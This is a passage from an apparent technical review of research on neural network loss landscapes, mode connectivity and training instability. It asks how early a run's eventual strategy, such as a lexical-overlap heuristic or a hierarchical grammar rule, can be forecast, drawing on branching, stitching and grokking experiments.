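In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) looked for the part of the network where the strategies diverge. They took the ten networks that did best on lexical overlap and the ten that did worst, from the same set of MNLI networks, and stitched the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. If the later layers can use the activations they receive, the stitched network should remain accurate on ordinary MNLI pairs.

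Joining any two networks at an early layer barely reduced accuracy. Once the first network supplied more than about three-quarters of the layers, joining a good network to a bad one reduced accuracy significantly, but joining two of the same kind still did not. The networks apparently learn the same features in most of their layers and differ only in the last few, nearest the classifier head.

Stitching therefore provides a second way to tell the networks apart using only ordinary data. Brown and colleagues' test was easier than Juneja and colleagues' because they chose the extremes in advance and did not try to sort all 100 networks automatically. They also used centered kernel alignment, which measures how similar two networks' activations are across a set of inputs, and it separated the groups in the same late layers. However, *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), an analysis of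 simplified networks with purely linear layers, shows that similar activations do not guarantee similar functions. Stitching is less prone to this problem because it measures how well the combined network performs the task.

### Curved paths of low loss still join the clusters

The MNLI clusters are separate only along straight lines, so "basin" here does not mean a valley with walls on every side. Juneja and colleagues also trained bent paths between a bag-of-words network and a network from the other cluster, adjusting each path until the ordinary loss stayed nearly constant along it. But the loss on lexical-overlap cases rose along the way, so the low-loss region between the clusters contains many networks that rely even more on the heuristic.

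Curved low-loss paths may exist between almost any two well-trained networks, though they can be hard to find. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, ran an older path-finding method four times on image classifiers with different starting weights. The highest training loss on the path ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, compared with about 0.01 for a well-trained network and about 2.3 for an untrained one. Their own method moves the weights a few layers at a time and retrains the network after every small step. It consistently found low-loss paths, with a maximum loss of 0.006 in one standard network. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, extended the approach to a model that generates images and one that matches images to captions.

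These results don't contradict Juneja and colleagues, but they limit what we can infer from a barrier. If a curve of low loss joins nearly every pair of good networks, finding one doesn't show whether two networks share a strategy. A straight path of low loss is informative because it is a much stricter requirement. The results also mean that a barrier on the straight path between clusters doesn't necessarily prevent a run from moving between them, though they don't show that training would follow a low-loss curve.

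### Reordered neurons can create false barriers

Two networks can have a barrier between them even if they compute the same function. For example, a small network with one input, x, and two hidden units can compute the absolute value of x. The units' input weights are 1 and −1, each unit outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and the network adds the two outputs. Swapping the units changes the input weights to −1 and 1 but not the function. Halfway between these two networks, both input weights are 0, so the network outputs 0 for every x.

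Because of permutation symmetry, reordering the neurons in a layer, together with their connections, moves a network to another point on the loss surface without changing what it does. In image classification, several studies have found that barriers between separately trained networks shrink or vanish after an algorithm puts their neurons in matching order. A barrier between two BERT networks could in principle also be due only to mismatched neuron order.

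Juneja and colleagues tested this by applying standard matching methods to the neurons in each attention head, a component that selects which other words in the text to draw information from. The best match they found left every neuron in place. They concluded that the clusters probably remain separate under reordering, but noted that a better ordering might exist.

Transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, have other symmetries as well. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes them for attention heads. Each head compares words using two weight matrices, the query and key matrices, and only a product of the two affects the result. Multiplying one matrix by any invertible matrix and cancelling the change in the other therefore alters the weights but not the network's behaviour. Rotary position encoding, now common in large language models,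 inserts a rotation between the two matrices, so most of these changes no longer cancel.

In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) accounted for these wider symmetries when aligning separately trained networks. They found straight paths with little or no barrier between image transformers and between small GPT-2 language models, even though reordering neurons alone often leaves a barrier in these cases. The permutation check on the BERT networks therefore didn't cover every possible alignment.

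Symmetry is still unlikely to explain the MNLI clusters. The runs started from the same pretrained weights, so their neurons began in the same order and orientation, and fine-tuning changes the weights relatively little. The stitching results support this, because Brown and colleagues passed activations from one network to another without adjustment, which would have failed if fine-tuning had scrambled the early layers. If runs are pretrained separately, a barrier between them is weak evidence of different strategies until someone has aligned the networks.

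### Image networks trained to use different cues

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, built networks whose strategies they already knew and then looked for barriers, whereas Juneja and colleagues started with barriers and asked what the networks were doing.

Researchers added a coloured box, three pixels wide, to small photographs from CIFAR-10, and the position of the box revealed the class of the picture. Networks trained with the box came to depend on it, because it is easier to use than the shape of a plane or a cat. Networks trained without it had to use the picture itself. Both kinds of network classified images with boxes accurately, so both had low loss on the same data.

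To confirm the difference, Lubana and colleagues removed the box, moved it to a random position, or kept it and swapped in a picture of another class. This resembles testing with a diagnostic set, except that the researchers can change each feature separately. They define two networks as mechanistically similar if both are unaffected by the same set of changes to the input. A network that ignores the box and one that ignores the picture are dissimilar by this definition.

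The straight path between the two kinds of network had a barrier, and it remained after Lubana and colleagues matched up the neurons. They could easily find curved paths of low loss, using the form

θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂,

where θ₁₂ is a third set of weights, trained to bend the path around the barrier. The geometry was thus the same as for the BERT clusters, with different data, different network designs and known strategies. An important difference is that these networks had different training data. The experiment supports a link between barriers and strategies, but it doesn't show that a change of seed can send a run to one side or the other.

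Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two networks have a barrier between them that no symmetry of the architecture can remove, they must be mechanistically dissimilar. They show that this holds for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data, and support it with experiments on larger networks. In one experiment, they trained networks on images with boxes and then fine-tuned them on images without boxes. At a low or medium fine-tuning learning rate, there was usually no barrier between the network before and after fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned network still relied on the box whenever one was present. A high learning rate produced a barrier, and the fine-tuned network ignored the box.

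They also tried creating a barrier deliberately. Their method fine-tunes a network on 2,500 images without boxes and rewards it for high loss on the straight path back to its original weights. One group of networks was first trained on data in which 60% of the images had boxes. When the box indicated one class and the picture showed another, these networks followed the box's class 83.4% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.75% of the time after the new method, about what guessing would give. Accuracy on images without boxes hardly changed (75.7% and 74.1%). However, the method also trains the network to produce similar activations for images with and without boxes. Both parts were necessary, so the barrier alone did not change the strategy.

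### A missing barrier says less than a barrier

The conjecture lets us infer different strategies from a barrier, but not the same strategy from the absence of one. Lubana and colleagues point out that dissimilar networks can, in theory, be linearly connected, and in their simplified setting this happens when the two rules are similarly complex. Two equally simple shortcuts might therefore share a basin, and a method based on barriers would not distinguish them.

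Behaviour can also change along the path even when loss stays low. Hepburn and colleagues found that networks from the same basin made the same mistakes more often than networks from different basins, which supports the general link between position and behaviour. But they also found that accuracy sometimes fell by up to 15% along a path with only a small loss barrier. Loss depends on how much probability a network assigns to the right answers, while accuracy is how often its first choice is right, so one can change much more than the other.

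Later papers have mostly cited these findings without repeating the experiments. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) treats both the BERT result and the image result as established, and adds theoretical examples in which linear connectivity fails. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, still presents Lubana and colleagues' claim as a conjecture. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the BERT clusters with new seeds or a newer language model, so the best example of clusters that match heuristics is still one set of 100 networks, with 12 in the smaller cluster.

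## How early is the outcome fixed?

The only direct evidence that a run's basin might be recognizable before training ends comes from Juneja and colleagues' work on finished clusters. They measured the convexity gap between every pair of their 100 QQP networks at three stages of fine-tuning and tracked each network's position relative to the two clusters. Networks near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre as training continued. Networks near the boundary in the more heuristic cluster tended to drift toward the other cluster.

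This suggests forecasting that a run well inside a cluster will stay there and that a run near the boundary may not. Juneja and colleagues list early detection as future work, but they did not measure how often a run's early position correctly predicts its final cluster, so there is no accuracy figure to compare with persistence or any other baseline.

The clusters also differed least in behaviour on QQP. The MNLI clusters differed far more, but Juneja and colleagues did not follow those networks through fine-tuning. The clusters should also sharpen somewhat regardless of what the networks learn, because all the runs start from the same pretrained weights and move apart as they train.

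A run that stays in its cluster might still have ended in the other one if the remaining training examples had been shuffled differently. The only way to find out is to repeat the rest of the training with the examples in a different order.

### Copying a checkpoint and training the copies

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) introduced an experiment in which they trained an image classifier to step k, made two copies, and trained each copy to the end with different noise (a different order of examples and different random alterations of the images). They then measured the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two final networks. The instability at step k is the highest error on that line minus the average error at its two ends. They called a network stable if its instability was below 2 percentage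 points. They averaged each result over three sets of initial weights and three data orders.

| Network | Images | Point in training from which copies end up connected |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | The start |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

When the copies separated at the start, every network except LeNet had a barrier so high that mixtures of the two copies did no better than guessing. These figures use error on test images. On training images, ResNet-50 became stable later than the table shows, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any step tested.

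Later copies have less time to move apart, and copies made after the last step are identical, so some decline in instability is inevitable. To test whether this explained the decline, Frankle and colleagues gave every pair of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 copies a full-length training run, whatever the step at which they separated. The instability was indistinguishable from that of copies trained only for the remaining steps, so it depended on the state of the network at step k.

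*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a complementary check in which two networks with different early training switched to the same data order at the same point. They did not end up linearly connected, and the dominant directions in their weight matrices differed. Identical later training therefore does not bring networks into the same basin if their early training differed.

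### The limit on any forecast

Branching also sets a ceiling on how accurate a forecast can be. Imagine making a very large number of copies of one checkpoint and training each to the end with its own random noise. Suppose a share q of them end with strategy A and the rest with strategy B. A predictor that sees only the checkpoint cannot distinguish the copies, because they are identical at that moment. If it predicts A, it is right for a share q of them, and if it predicts B, it is right for a share 1 − q. A predictor that chooses at random, naming A with probability p, is right with probability

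pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Suppose a fraction q of the copies trained from a checkpoint end with strategy A and the rest end with B. The expected accuracy of a predictor that sees only this checkpoint is a weighted average of q and 1 − q, so it can't exceed max(q, 1 − q). If 70% of the copies end with A, the maximum accuracy is 70%. With more than two strategies, the maximum is the largest share, and for a collection of different checkpoints, it is the average of their individual maximums.

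The ceiling applies only if the noise in the rest of training is unknown. A developer who has already fixed the order of the remaining examples has more information than the checkpoint contains, but the only obvious way to use it is to finish the training run. Because the ceiling concerns only the final strategy, it also holds for runs that switch strategies along the way.

The 100 MNLI runs amount to a branching experiment with 100 copies made just before fine-tuning began. Twelve ended in the bag-of-words cluster, so the best estimate of the ceiling on forecast accuracy at that point is 88%. Always predicting the larger cluster gives the same accuracy. The pretrained BERT weights therefore cannot improve on that baseline. A useful forecast would need information specific to each run, such as its classifier's initial weights or what happens during fine-tuning.

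Averaged over runs, the ceiling never falls as training proceeds. Suppose q is 0.5 for every run at the start, and by halfway it is 0.9 for half the runs and 0.1 for the others. The average q is still 0.5, but the ceiling has risen from 50% to 90%. This holds in general because q at any step is the average of the values the run's copies will reach later, and the maximum of two averages is never more than the average of the maximums.

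Estimating q for one checkpoint takes many copies. With two possible strategies, two copies end with the same one with probability q² + (1 − q)². This is 0.82 when q is 0.9, so one matching pair is weak evidence about q. Even if 20 copies all ended with strategy A, q could plausibly be as low as 0.86.

Frankle and colleagues did not estimate q for any strategy, because they measured only the error on ordinary images. If every basin corresponded to one strategy, a stable checkpoint would have a q close to 0 or 1. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes in its account of branching that copies with no barrier between them may still use different mechanisms. Measuring the ceiling for a heuristic would therefore require testing the finished copies on a diagnostic set.

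### Copies keep some freedom after the barrier disappears

Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) repeated the branching experiment in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, using ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a deeper network on a similar dataset with 100 classes. The loss barrier between the copies again fell quickly as the branching point moved later. They also measured the curvature of the loss surface, or how steeply the loss rises around a point. Curvature was higher between the two copies than at either copy, and this bump persisted to later branching points than the loss barrier did.

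Curvature matters because training is noisy. In a valley of the loss landscape with a level floor, random steps keep pushing the network a little way up the walls, which raises the loss more where the walls are steeper. The net effect is to push the network along the floor toward the wider parts of the valley. In a simplified model, Di Carlo and colleagues derive a force proportional to the noise and to how fast the logarithm of the curvature changes along the floor. They call the resulting obstacles entropic barriers.

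To observe the force, they placed networks partway along a curved low-loss path between two separately trained networks, then continued training, returning each network to the path after every 15 steps. The networks moved toward the nearer end of the path, even where the loss rose slightly in that direction. The movement was faster with smaller batches and a higher learning rate, both of which add noise.

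A run could therefore enter its final basin early and still be settling into one part of it much later. Di Carlo and colleagues did not test whether models in different parts of a basin use different strategies, so it is unclear whether this later settling matters for a forecast.

Language models also seem to settle gradually. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) trained small models that predict text one character at a time. They copied checkpoints at several points and gave each copy the same remaining data in a different order. They then compared how much the finished copies disagreed in their predictions with how much fully independent runs disagreed. If the copies separate at step b of a run of length T, the share of the disagreement that disappears is approximately

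0.857 × (b/T)^0.445.

Copies of a run that separate halfway through training disagree about 63% less than independent runs do. At 3% of training, where ResNet-20 became stable, the formula gives a reduction of only 18%. The formula can't hold right to the end of training, because it gives a reduction of 86% for copies made after the last step, which would agree completely. Nothing in this pattern suggests a single moment at which the outcome becomes fixed.

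The two results don't necessarily conflict, because networks in the same basin can still give different answers. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured disagreement about the next character in text, while Frankle and colleagues measured barriers between image classifiers. A forecaster should not assume that 3% or 20% of training is enough for a language model, or that all of a model's behaviour has settled once the barrier vanishes.

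### Changing one weight at the start

In ordinary branching, the copies receive different noise at every step after they separate, so the experiment can't show how small a disturbance can send them to different basins. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network to step t, copied it, and made a single small change to the weights of one copy. Both copies then continued with exactly the same examples, image alterations and computations. Without the change, the copies ended up identical, so any difference between them at the end came from the change.

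The change was either a random vector or an extra training step on a random batch, scaled to a chosen size. In ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, an early change 0.01% the size of the initial weights led to a large barrier at the end of training. Changing a single weight by less than the usual hardware rounding differences was enough.

Jordan had already found that two networks differing in one initial weight disagreed on nearly as many images as two networks with different seeds. The barriers show that such a change can also send a run to a different basin. Predicting the outcome from the initial weights alone would therefore require more numerical precision than ordinary training preserves.

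This extreme sensitivity is brief. Kwok and colleagues found that the same small changes caused much lower barriers when made just 0.5% of the way through training. That is well within the warm-up, when the learning rate rose gradually over the first 2% of training. Halfway through training, only changes about 10% the size of the initial weights produced any barrier. The networks kept becoming more stable throughout training, even after they could withstand ordinary training noise.

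A longer warm-up and a wider, shallower network both made runs more stable. Even together, they did not remove the barriers caused by changes at the start. The direction of the change mattered little at first but more later, so a run may be stable against one kind of change and still be vulnerable to another.

Kwok and colleagues also checked whether the copies differed only in the order of their neurons. Matching up the neurons did not lower the barriers, although a better matching might exist. Copies with higher barriers between them had less similar activations in the last part of the network, which suggests that they computed different things. None of these tests used a diagnostic set, so it is unknown whether the copies followed different strategies.

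The comparison with a butterfly's effect on the weather is loose. In a simple chaotic system, a small difference grows exponentially, but neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew that way.

### More pretraining can make fine-tuning less stable

A pretrained network has already passed through the unstable early part of its first training, so fine-tuning might be predictable from the start, as it was for the small image classifiers. Kwok and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50 on one of the two CIFAR sets and fine-tuned it on the other. When they started from a late pretraining checkpoint, changes of up to 1% of the initial weights' size produced almost no barrier. A network fine-tuned from a checkpoint 0.24% of the way through pretraining behaved more like one trained from scratch.

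Language models did not follow this pattern consistently, so better pretraining doesn't guarantee a more predictable basin. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on five text tasks from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. Changes made earlier in fine-tuning always led to higher barriers, as in the image experiments. But on two of the tasks, the barriers were highest when fine-tuning started from the final pretraining checkpoint. On one of these, QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the final checkpoint also gave the best test accuracy after fine-tuning, at 91%, compared with 84% for the earliest.

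Kwok and colleagues saw the same tendency in OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems from checkpoints at the beginning, middle and end of its pretraining, and later checkpoints led to higher barriers. An image transformer given an extra round of training on ImageNet also had barriers about ten times as high as those of a model of the same size without it. They suspect that a network can become so specialized in its pretraining data that small changes disrupt it, but they did not test this. They averaged each fine-tuning result over only two runs, so the exceptions are better evidence that more pretraining can reduce stability than of how often it does.

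The BERT results also bear on whether the distance between two networks could replace the barrier. Barriers rose closely with distance in small image classifiers, but in fine-tuned BERT the two had little or no relation on some tasks, including QNLI. Juneja and colleagues found that both distance and the convexity gap predicted the heuristic on MNLI. Tasks on which these two predictors diverge would be good for testing which one matters, if diagnostic sets exist for those tasks.

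### Does pretraining settle the matter first?

If networks with different pretraining seeds generalize differently after the same fine-tuning, part of the outcome must have been decided before fine-tuning began. Yang and Park's 278 city networks allow a direct test. Their pretraining losses were nearly equal, but their accuracy on mixed city problems after fine-tuning varied widely. Pretraining loss had a correlation of −0.41 with this accuracy, so it accounted for only about 17% of the variation.

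Yang and Park count a network as generalizing if its accuracy on mixed problems is above 0.205. A network that always gave the most common angle would score 0.10, and networks whose pretraining never related the Americas to the rest of the world scored at most 0.20. Of the 278 runs, 216 did not generalize by the 0.205 standard, 47 were boundary cases with scores up to 0.30, and 15 scored higher.

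They fine-tuned seven networks with 14 seeds each, which amounts to branching at the end of pretraining. The table gives the resulting accuracy on mixed problems.

| Pretrained network | Lowest score | Median score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier | 0.336 | 0.392 | 0.446 |
| Good | 0.315 | 0.342 | 0.355 |
| Boundary | 0.169 | 0.228 | 0.347 |
| Boundary | 0.139 | 0.231 | 0.308 |
| Boundary | 0.093 | 0.129 | 0.308 |
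| Bad | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.098 |
| Bad | 0.066 | 0.084 | 0.098 |

Every copy of the top two networks generalized and no copy of the bottom two did, so pretraining had already determined the outcome for those four. Either outcome was still possible for the boundary networks.

The pretraining seed accounted for 90% of the variance in this grid, but that figure is inflated because Yang and Park chose the seven networks to cover the full range. In a second experiment, they picked 43 networks at random and fine-tuned each with ten seeds. The pretraining seed then accounted for 74% of the variance.

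The second figure implies an upper limit on the accuracy of forecasts made before fine-tuning. When the outcome is a score, the best possible forecast for a checkpoint is the average score of its copies, which leaves the variation among those copies unexplained. A predictor that uses only the pretrained network could therefore explain at most about 74% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.86.

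Known predictors fall far short of this. Yang and Park gave each pretrained network 2,500 problems, recorded its activations at the equals sign, and fitted a linear probe to predict the correct angle from those activations. The probe was better than the pretraining loss at picking out exceptional networks, with 7 of the 15 good networks in its top tenth. Across all 278 networks, however, its correlation with accuracy on mixed problems was only 0.32, slightly weaker than that of the loss. Summary measures of the shape of a network's internal map of the cities were nearly useless, with correlations of at most 0.16.

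### When during pretraining does the ranking appear?

Yang and Park fine-tuned the 266 runs at the same held-out loss. Accuracy on mixed problems still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45, and its correlation with the results from the final checkpoints was 0.84. In the random sample of 43 networks, the expected correlation between two fine-tunings of the same finished network was only about 0.74. This comparison is rough because the samples differ and the 266 runs probably shared one fine-tuning seed, which would raise their correlation. Still, the rest of pretraining seems to have changed the ranking very little.

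The ranking may have been in place much earlier, but this experiment can't show it because even the fastest run was about 35% of the way through pretraining when it reached the chosen loss. In Yang and Park's plots of the internal maps at ten checkpoints, runs looked different from one another early on and kept those differences. This is only a visual impression, and the measures of the finished maps hardly predicted the outcome.

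A developer could not have told the good runs from the bad ones using the usual training charts. Their loss curves were indistinguishable over the first 5,000 steps, and accuracy on the pretraining tasks did not separate them at 42 checkpoints spread over the whole of pretraining.

### Copying one network's activations into another

The correlations don't prove that anything inside the pretrained network causes it to generalize. To test this, Yang and Park used distillation, which trains one network to imitate another. The teacher was one of their best networks and the recipients were two that did not generalize. They continued each recipient's pretraining while penalizing the difference between its activations and the teacher's in the fifth of its six layers. They then fine-tuned the recipient with the penalty still in place. Written out, the penalty is

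‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²,

where h₅ is the fifth layer's activations on an input x, and θ stands for a network's weights.

The recipients' accuracy on mixed problems rose from less than 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.27. The one recipient tested with extra pretraining but no penalty scored 0.10. Yang and Park also trained recipients to imitate the teacher's predictions instead of its activations. These recipients' next-character predictions then matched the teacher's more often, but their accuracy on mixed problems stayed at 0.07. Two networks can therefore behave almost identically during pretraining and still respond differently to fine-tuning.

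In a separate version of the experiment, adding each city's true coordinates to the network's activations throughout training had an even larger effect, raising accuracy on mixed problems from 0.17 to 0.90. Adding coordinates that belonged to other cities had no effect, so the benefit came from the correct geometry and not merely from having a consistent label for each city.

The result partly carried over to small language models. The weakest of ten Pythia models with 160 million weights scored 0.22 on questions that combine two separately learned facts. Copying activations from the tenth of 12 layers in a stronger model raised this to 0.40. Copying from the second layer helped no more than a penalty that kept the weaker model close to its own original activations. A similar test at a model size of 410 million weights also worked best in the deep layers.

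A network's activations may not be enough to forecast the outcome. The city recipients reached only about 0.28, although the teacher scored at least 0.40. In a larger experiment with 274 teachers, the recipient's gain had a correlation of 0.70 with how well each teacher generalized when its own fine-tuning penalized changes to its activations. But in a shorter experiment with 29 teachers, gains did not follow the teachers' scores after ordinary fine-tuning (correlation −0.21). Yang and Park's explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning can reshape the activations, so its result depends on more than the quality of the pretrained ones. They have not found which property of the activations decides the outcome, and a forecaster would need to know that or learn it from many finished runs.

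### Why BERT runs with the same pretraining still diverge

The 100 MNLI runs shared their pretraining but varied widely on lexical-overlap cases, perhaps because BERT is a boundary case for the lexical-overlap heuristic. Yang and Park's boundary networks also varied widely with the fine-tuning seed. On passive sentences, all 100 MNLI runs failed almost completely, so the seed had almost no effect there. Pretraining can thus settle the outcome for one rule but leave it dependent on the fine-tuning seed for another.

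The MNLI runs also had more randomness in fine-tuning than Yang and Park's runs, which differed only in the order of the examples. The new, randomly initialized classifiers in the MNLI runs probably caused part of the divergence.

When Sellam and colleagues pretrained BERT repeatedly, pretraining narrowed the range of outcomes, but later training also affected them. Runs that shared a pretrained copy agreed more often than runs that did not, but they still disagreed on some cases.

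A sensible first step with any pretrained model is to fine-tune several copies and test them on the diagnostic set. If they all generalize the same way, the outcome of further runs is largely predictable before fine-tuning starts. If they differ, as the BERT runs did, the pretrained weights can only be used to estimate how likely each strategy is, and predicting what a particular run will do requires evidence from its fine-tuning.

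## Do runs commit to one strategy or switch between them?

A forecast of a run's final strategy assumes that the run settles on one. If its behaviour is still changing when training ends, stopping slightly earlier might have given a different final strategy.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, in *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024, revised 2025), studied whether small language models learning grammar commit to one rule during training. Some runs settled on one rule, while others switched back and forth between two for much of training. All of the runs scored perfectly on ordinary tests.

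### Two rules for the same sentences

The first task, question formation, is to turn a statement into a question. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "does" or "don't") to the front. The hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. In this example, both rules move "does".

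The rules produce different questions when another clause comes between the subject and its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" None of the training questions are formed from sentences like this, so they fit both rules. The diagnostic set contains only such sentences, so a network that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% on it and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%.

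The second task, tense inflection, is to change a past-tense sentence to the present tense. Under the hierarchical rule, the verb agrees with its subject, and under the linear rule, it agrees with the most recent noun. For "My zebra behind the peacock smiled", both rules give "smiles" because the subject, "zebra", and the most recent noun, "peacock", are both singular. For "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the hierarchical rule gives "smiles" and the linear rule gives "smile".

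Researchers usually score only the first word of each question, so a network that scores 100% always picks the right auxiliary but may still get the rest of the sentence wrong. DuSell and Cotterell also checked the whole question in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025). They report that earlier networks typically scored 0% on this stricter test, and that one of their designs averaged 32%.

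### Measuring how much a run switches

Qin and colleagues trained networks with the same 50 seeds in each main experiment. Each run lasted 300,000 steps, and they tested a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, which gives about 150 measurements per run. They summarized the changes in diagnostic accuracy with total variation, the average size of the change from one checkpoint to the next:

TV = (1/|T|) × Σ |Acc(t) − Acc(t−1)|,

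where Acc(t) is the accuracy at checkpoint t and |T| is the number of changes.

Suppose five successive checkpoints score 0%, 60%, 20%, 90% and 30%. The total variation is (60 + 40 + 70 + 60)/4 = 57.5 points. If the scores are 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% and 100%, the only change is 100 points, so the total variation is 100/4 = 25 points. Over a full run of 150 changes, a single switch from 0% to 100% would add only about 0.7 points. A low total variation therefore rules out repeated swings but not a single switch.

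### Stable runs follow one rule

In the question task, every stable run ended with a diagnostic accuracy close to either 0% or 100%, for all five mixtures of training data that Qin and colleagues tried. When the data mixed sentences that favoured different rules, some seeds led to a stable linear rule and others to a stable hierarchical one. The less stable a run was, the less consistently its final network applied either rule. The final scores formed two clear clusters only when Qin and colleagues left out the unstable runs.

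This pattern could arise partly because a score near 0% or 100% has little room to move in one direction, while a score near 50% can move a long way in both. But Qin and colleagues also found stable runs with intermediate scores when the training sentences had very little variety.

The usual metrics, training loss and in-distribution accuracy, were steady within each run and similar across seeds, even in runs whose diagnostic accuracy rose and fell sharply. Some runs remained unstable even though the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, shrank throughout training.

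The same thing happens in arithmetic. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) describes networks trained to add numbers of up to 16 digits while learning related tasks with up to 32. Accuracy on additions of up to 16 digits rose quickly and stayed high, but accuracy on additions of 17 to 32 digits fluctuated during training and varied widely between runs with different initial weights.

### A late switch is possible

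Early behaviour can be a poor guide to later behaviour even when it is the same in every run. On the original question data, Qin and colleagues' runs progressed similarly until the training loss levelled off, when all of them scored 0% on the diagnostic set. Some then moved to the hierarchical rule, while others swung back and forth. The persistence baseline would have predicted the linear rule for every run.

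Murty, Sharma and colleagues had already found that such a switch could come late (*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, 2023). They named it structural grokking, after grokking, in which a network starts to do well on test data long after it has mastered its training data. In structural grokking, the network already does well on ordinary test data but only later improves on sentences with unfamiliar structures.

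Murty and colleagues trained ten seeds at each of five network depths. At the best depth for the question task, average diagnostic accuracy was below 40% when a developer relying on ordinary validation scores would have stopped training, but almost 90% by the end. Earlier researchers had stopped at about the earlier point and concluded that transformers do not learn the hierarchical rule. Most seeds succeeded at intermediate depths, but few or none did in very shallow or very deep networks.

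Late changes can also make a network worse. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes "anti-grokking", a large drop in test accuracy long after a network has grokked, which occurred in two small models after greatly extended training. This was a loss of accuracy, not a switch between two known rules, but it means a long stable period does not guarantee the final result.

### Both rules can exist in one network

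A run may be able to switch because it has learned both rules. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* by pruning, or switching off some of a network's attention heads without changing any weights. They searched for one set of heads that would follow the hierarchical rule and another that would follow the linear rule.

At 15,000 steps, one network scored 30% on the diagnostic set. It scored 100% with some heads switched off, and 0% with a different set switched off, though in the second case it still answered every ordinary question correctly. A linear subnetwork first appeared at about 6,000 steps and a hierarchical one at about 9,000, when the full network scored only 5%. Both could still be found for most of the remaining training, as the full network moved toward the hierarchical rule.

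Pruning probably did not create the rules, even though the search used 100 diagnostic sentences to choose the heads. The same procedure failed on networks with random weights, and it found no linear subnetwork in networks whose training data included 10,000 extra examples that only the hierarchical rule fits. Both rules seem to persist because the training data is ambiguous.

Finding a hierarchical subnetwork early in training shows that the hierarchical rule is available to the network, but not that the network will end up using it. A small change in the balance between two rules the network already has may also be enough to cause a large swing in accuracy.

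Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, found a related reason for caution. They tracked networks during fine-tuning and saw accuracy on HANS, the diagnostic set for word-overlap heuristics, fluctuate while accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs stayed steady. Jordan's formula for the variance of test error assumes that errors on different examples are independent. When they are not, the variance has an extra term,

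(1/n²) × Σ Cov(cᵢ, cⱼ),

where cᵢ is 1 if a network gets example i right and 0 if it gets it wrong, and the sum covers all pairs of different examples. This term is large when many answers change together, and Zhou and colleagues found that it caused most of the instability.

Diagnostic sentences often share a template, so one small change in a network can flip its answers to thousands of them. The change in behaviour is real, but 10,000 similar sentences are closer to one measurement repeated many times than to 10,000 independent pieces of evidence.

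### How the training data shift the odds

The networks also had to copy statements unchanged, so Qin and colleagues could use these statements to change the evidence for each rule while keeping the questions ambiguous. The statements could include center-embedded sentences, in which a clause interrupts the main clause ("My unicorn who doesn't sing does move"), or right-branching sentences, in which extra clauses come at the end. Copying a center-embedded sentence doesn't reveal which auxiliary to move in a question.

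Qin and colleagues call the share of center-embedded sentences in the training data its complexity. None of the 50 seeds produced the hierarchical rule when the data had no center-embedded statements, but the runs strongly favoured it when all the statements were center-embedded. Adding just 1% right-branching statements made the hierarchical rule noticeably less likely, and more balanced mixtures produced more unstable runs.

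They also varied diversity, defined as the number of different sentence structures. They counted a run as committed to a rule if its final diagnostic accuracy was above 95% or below 5%. The results with center-embedded statements were as follows.

| Different structures among the statements | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable, but with no general rule |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable, with accuracy swinging during training |
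| 50 or more | Stable, with the hierarchical rule |

The networks in the first row had memorized particular structures. They applied the hierarchical rule to sentences like those they had copied and guessed on very different ones. Qin and colleagues found the same three stages in data where 99% of the statements were right-branching, except that high diversity led to the linear rule. Diversity thus affected whether a run adopted a general rule, and complexity affected which rule it adopted.

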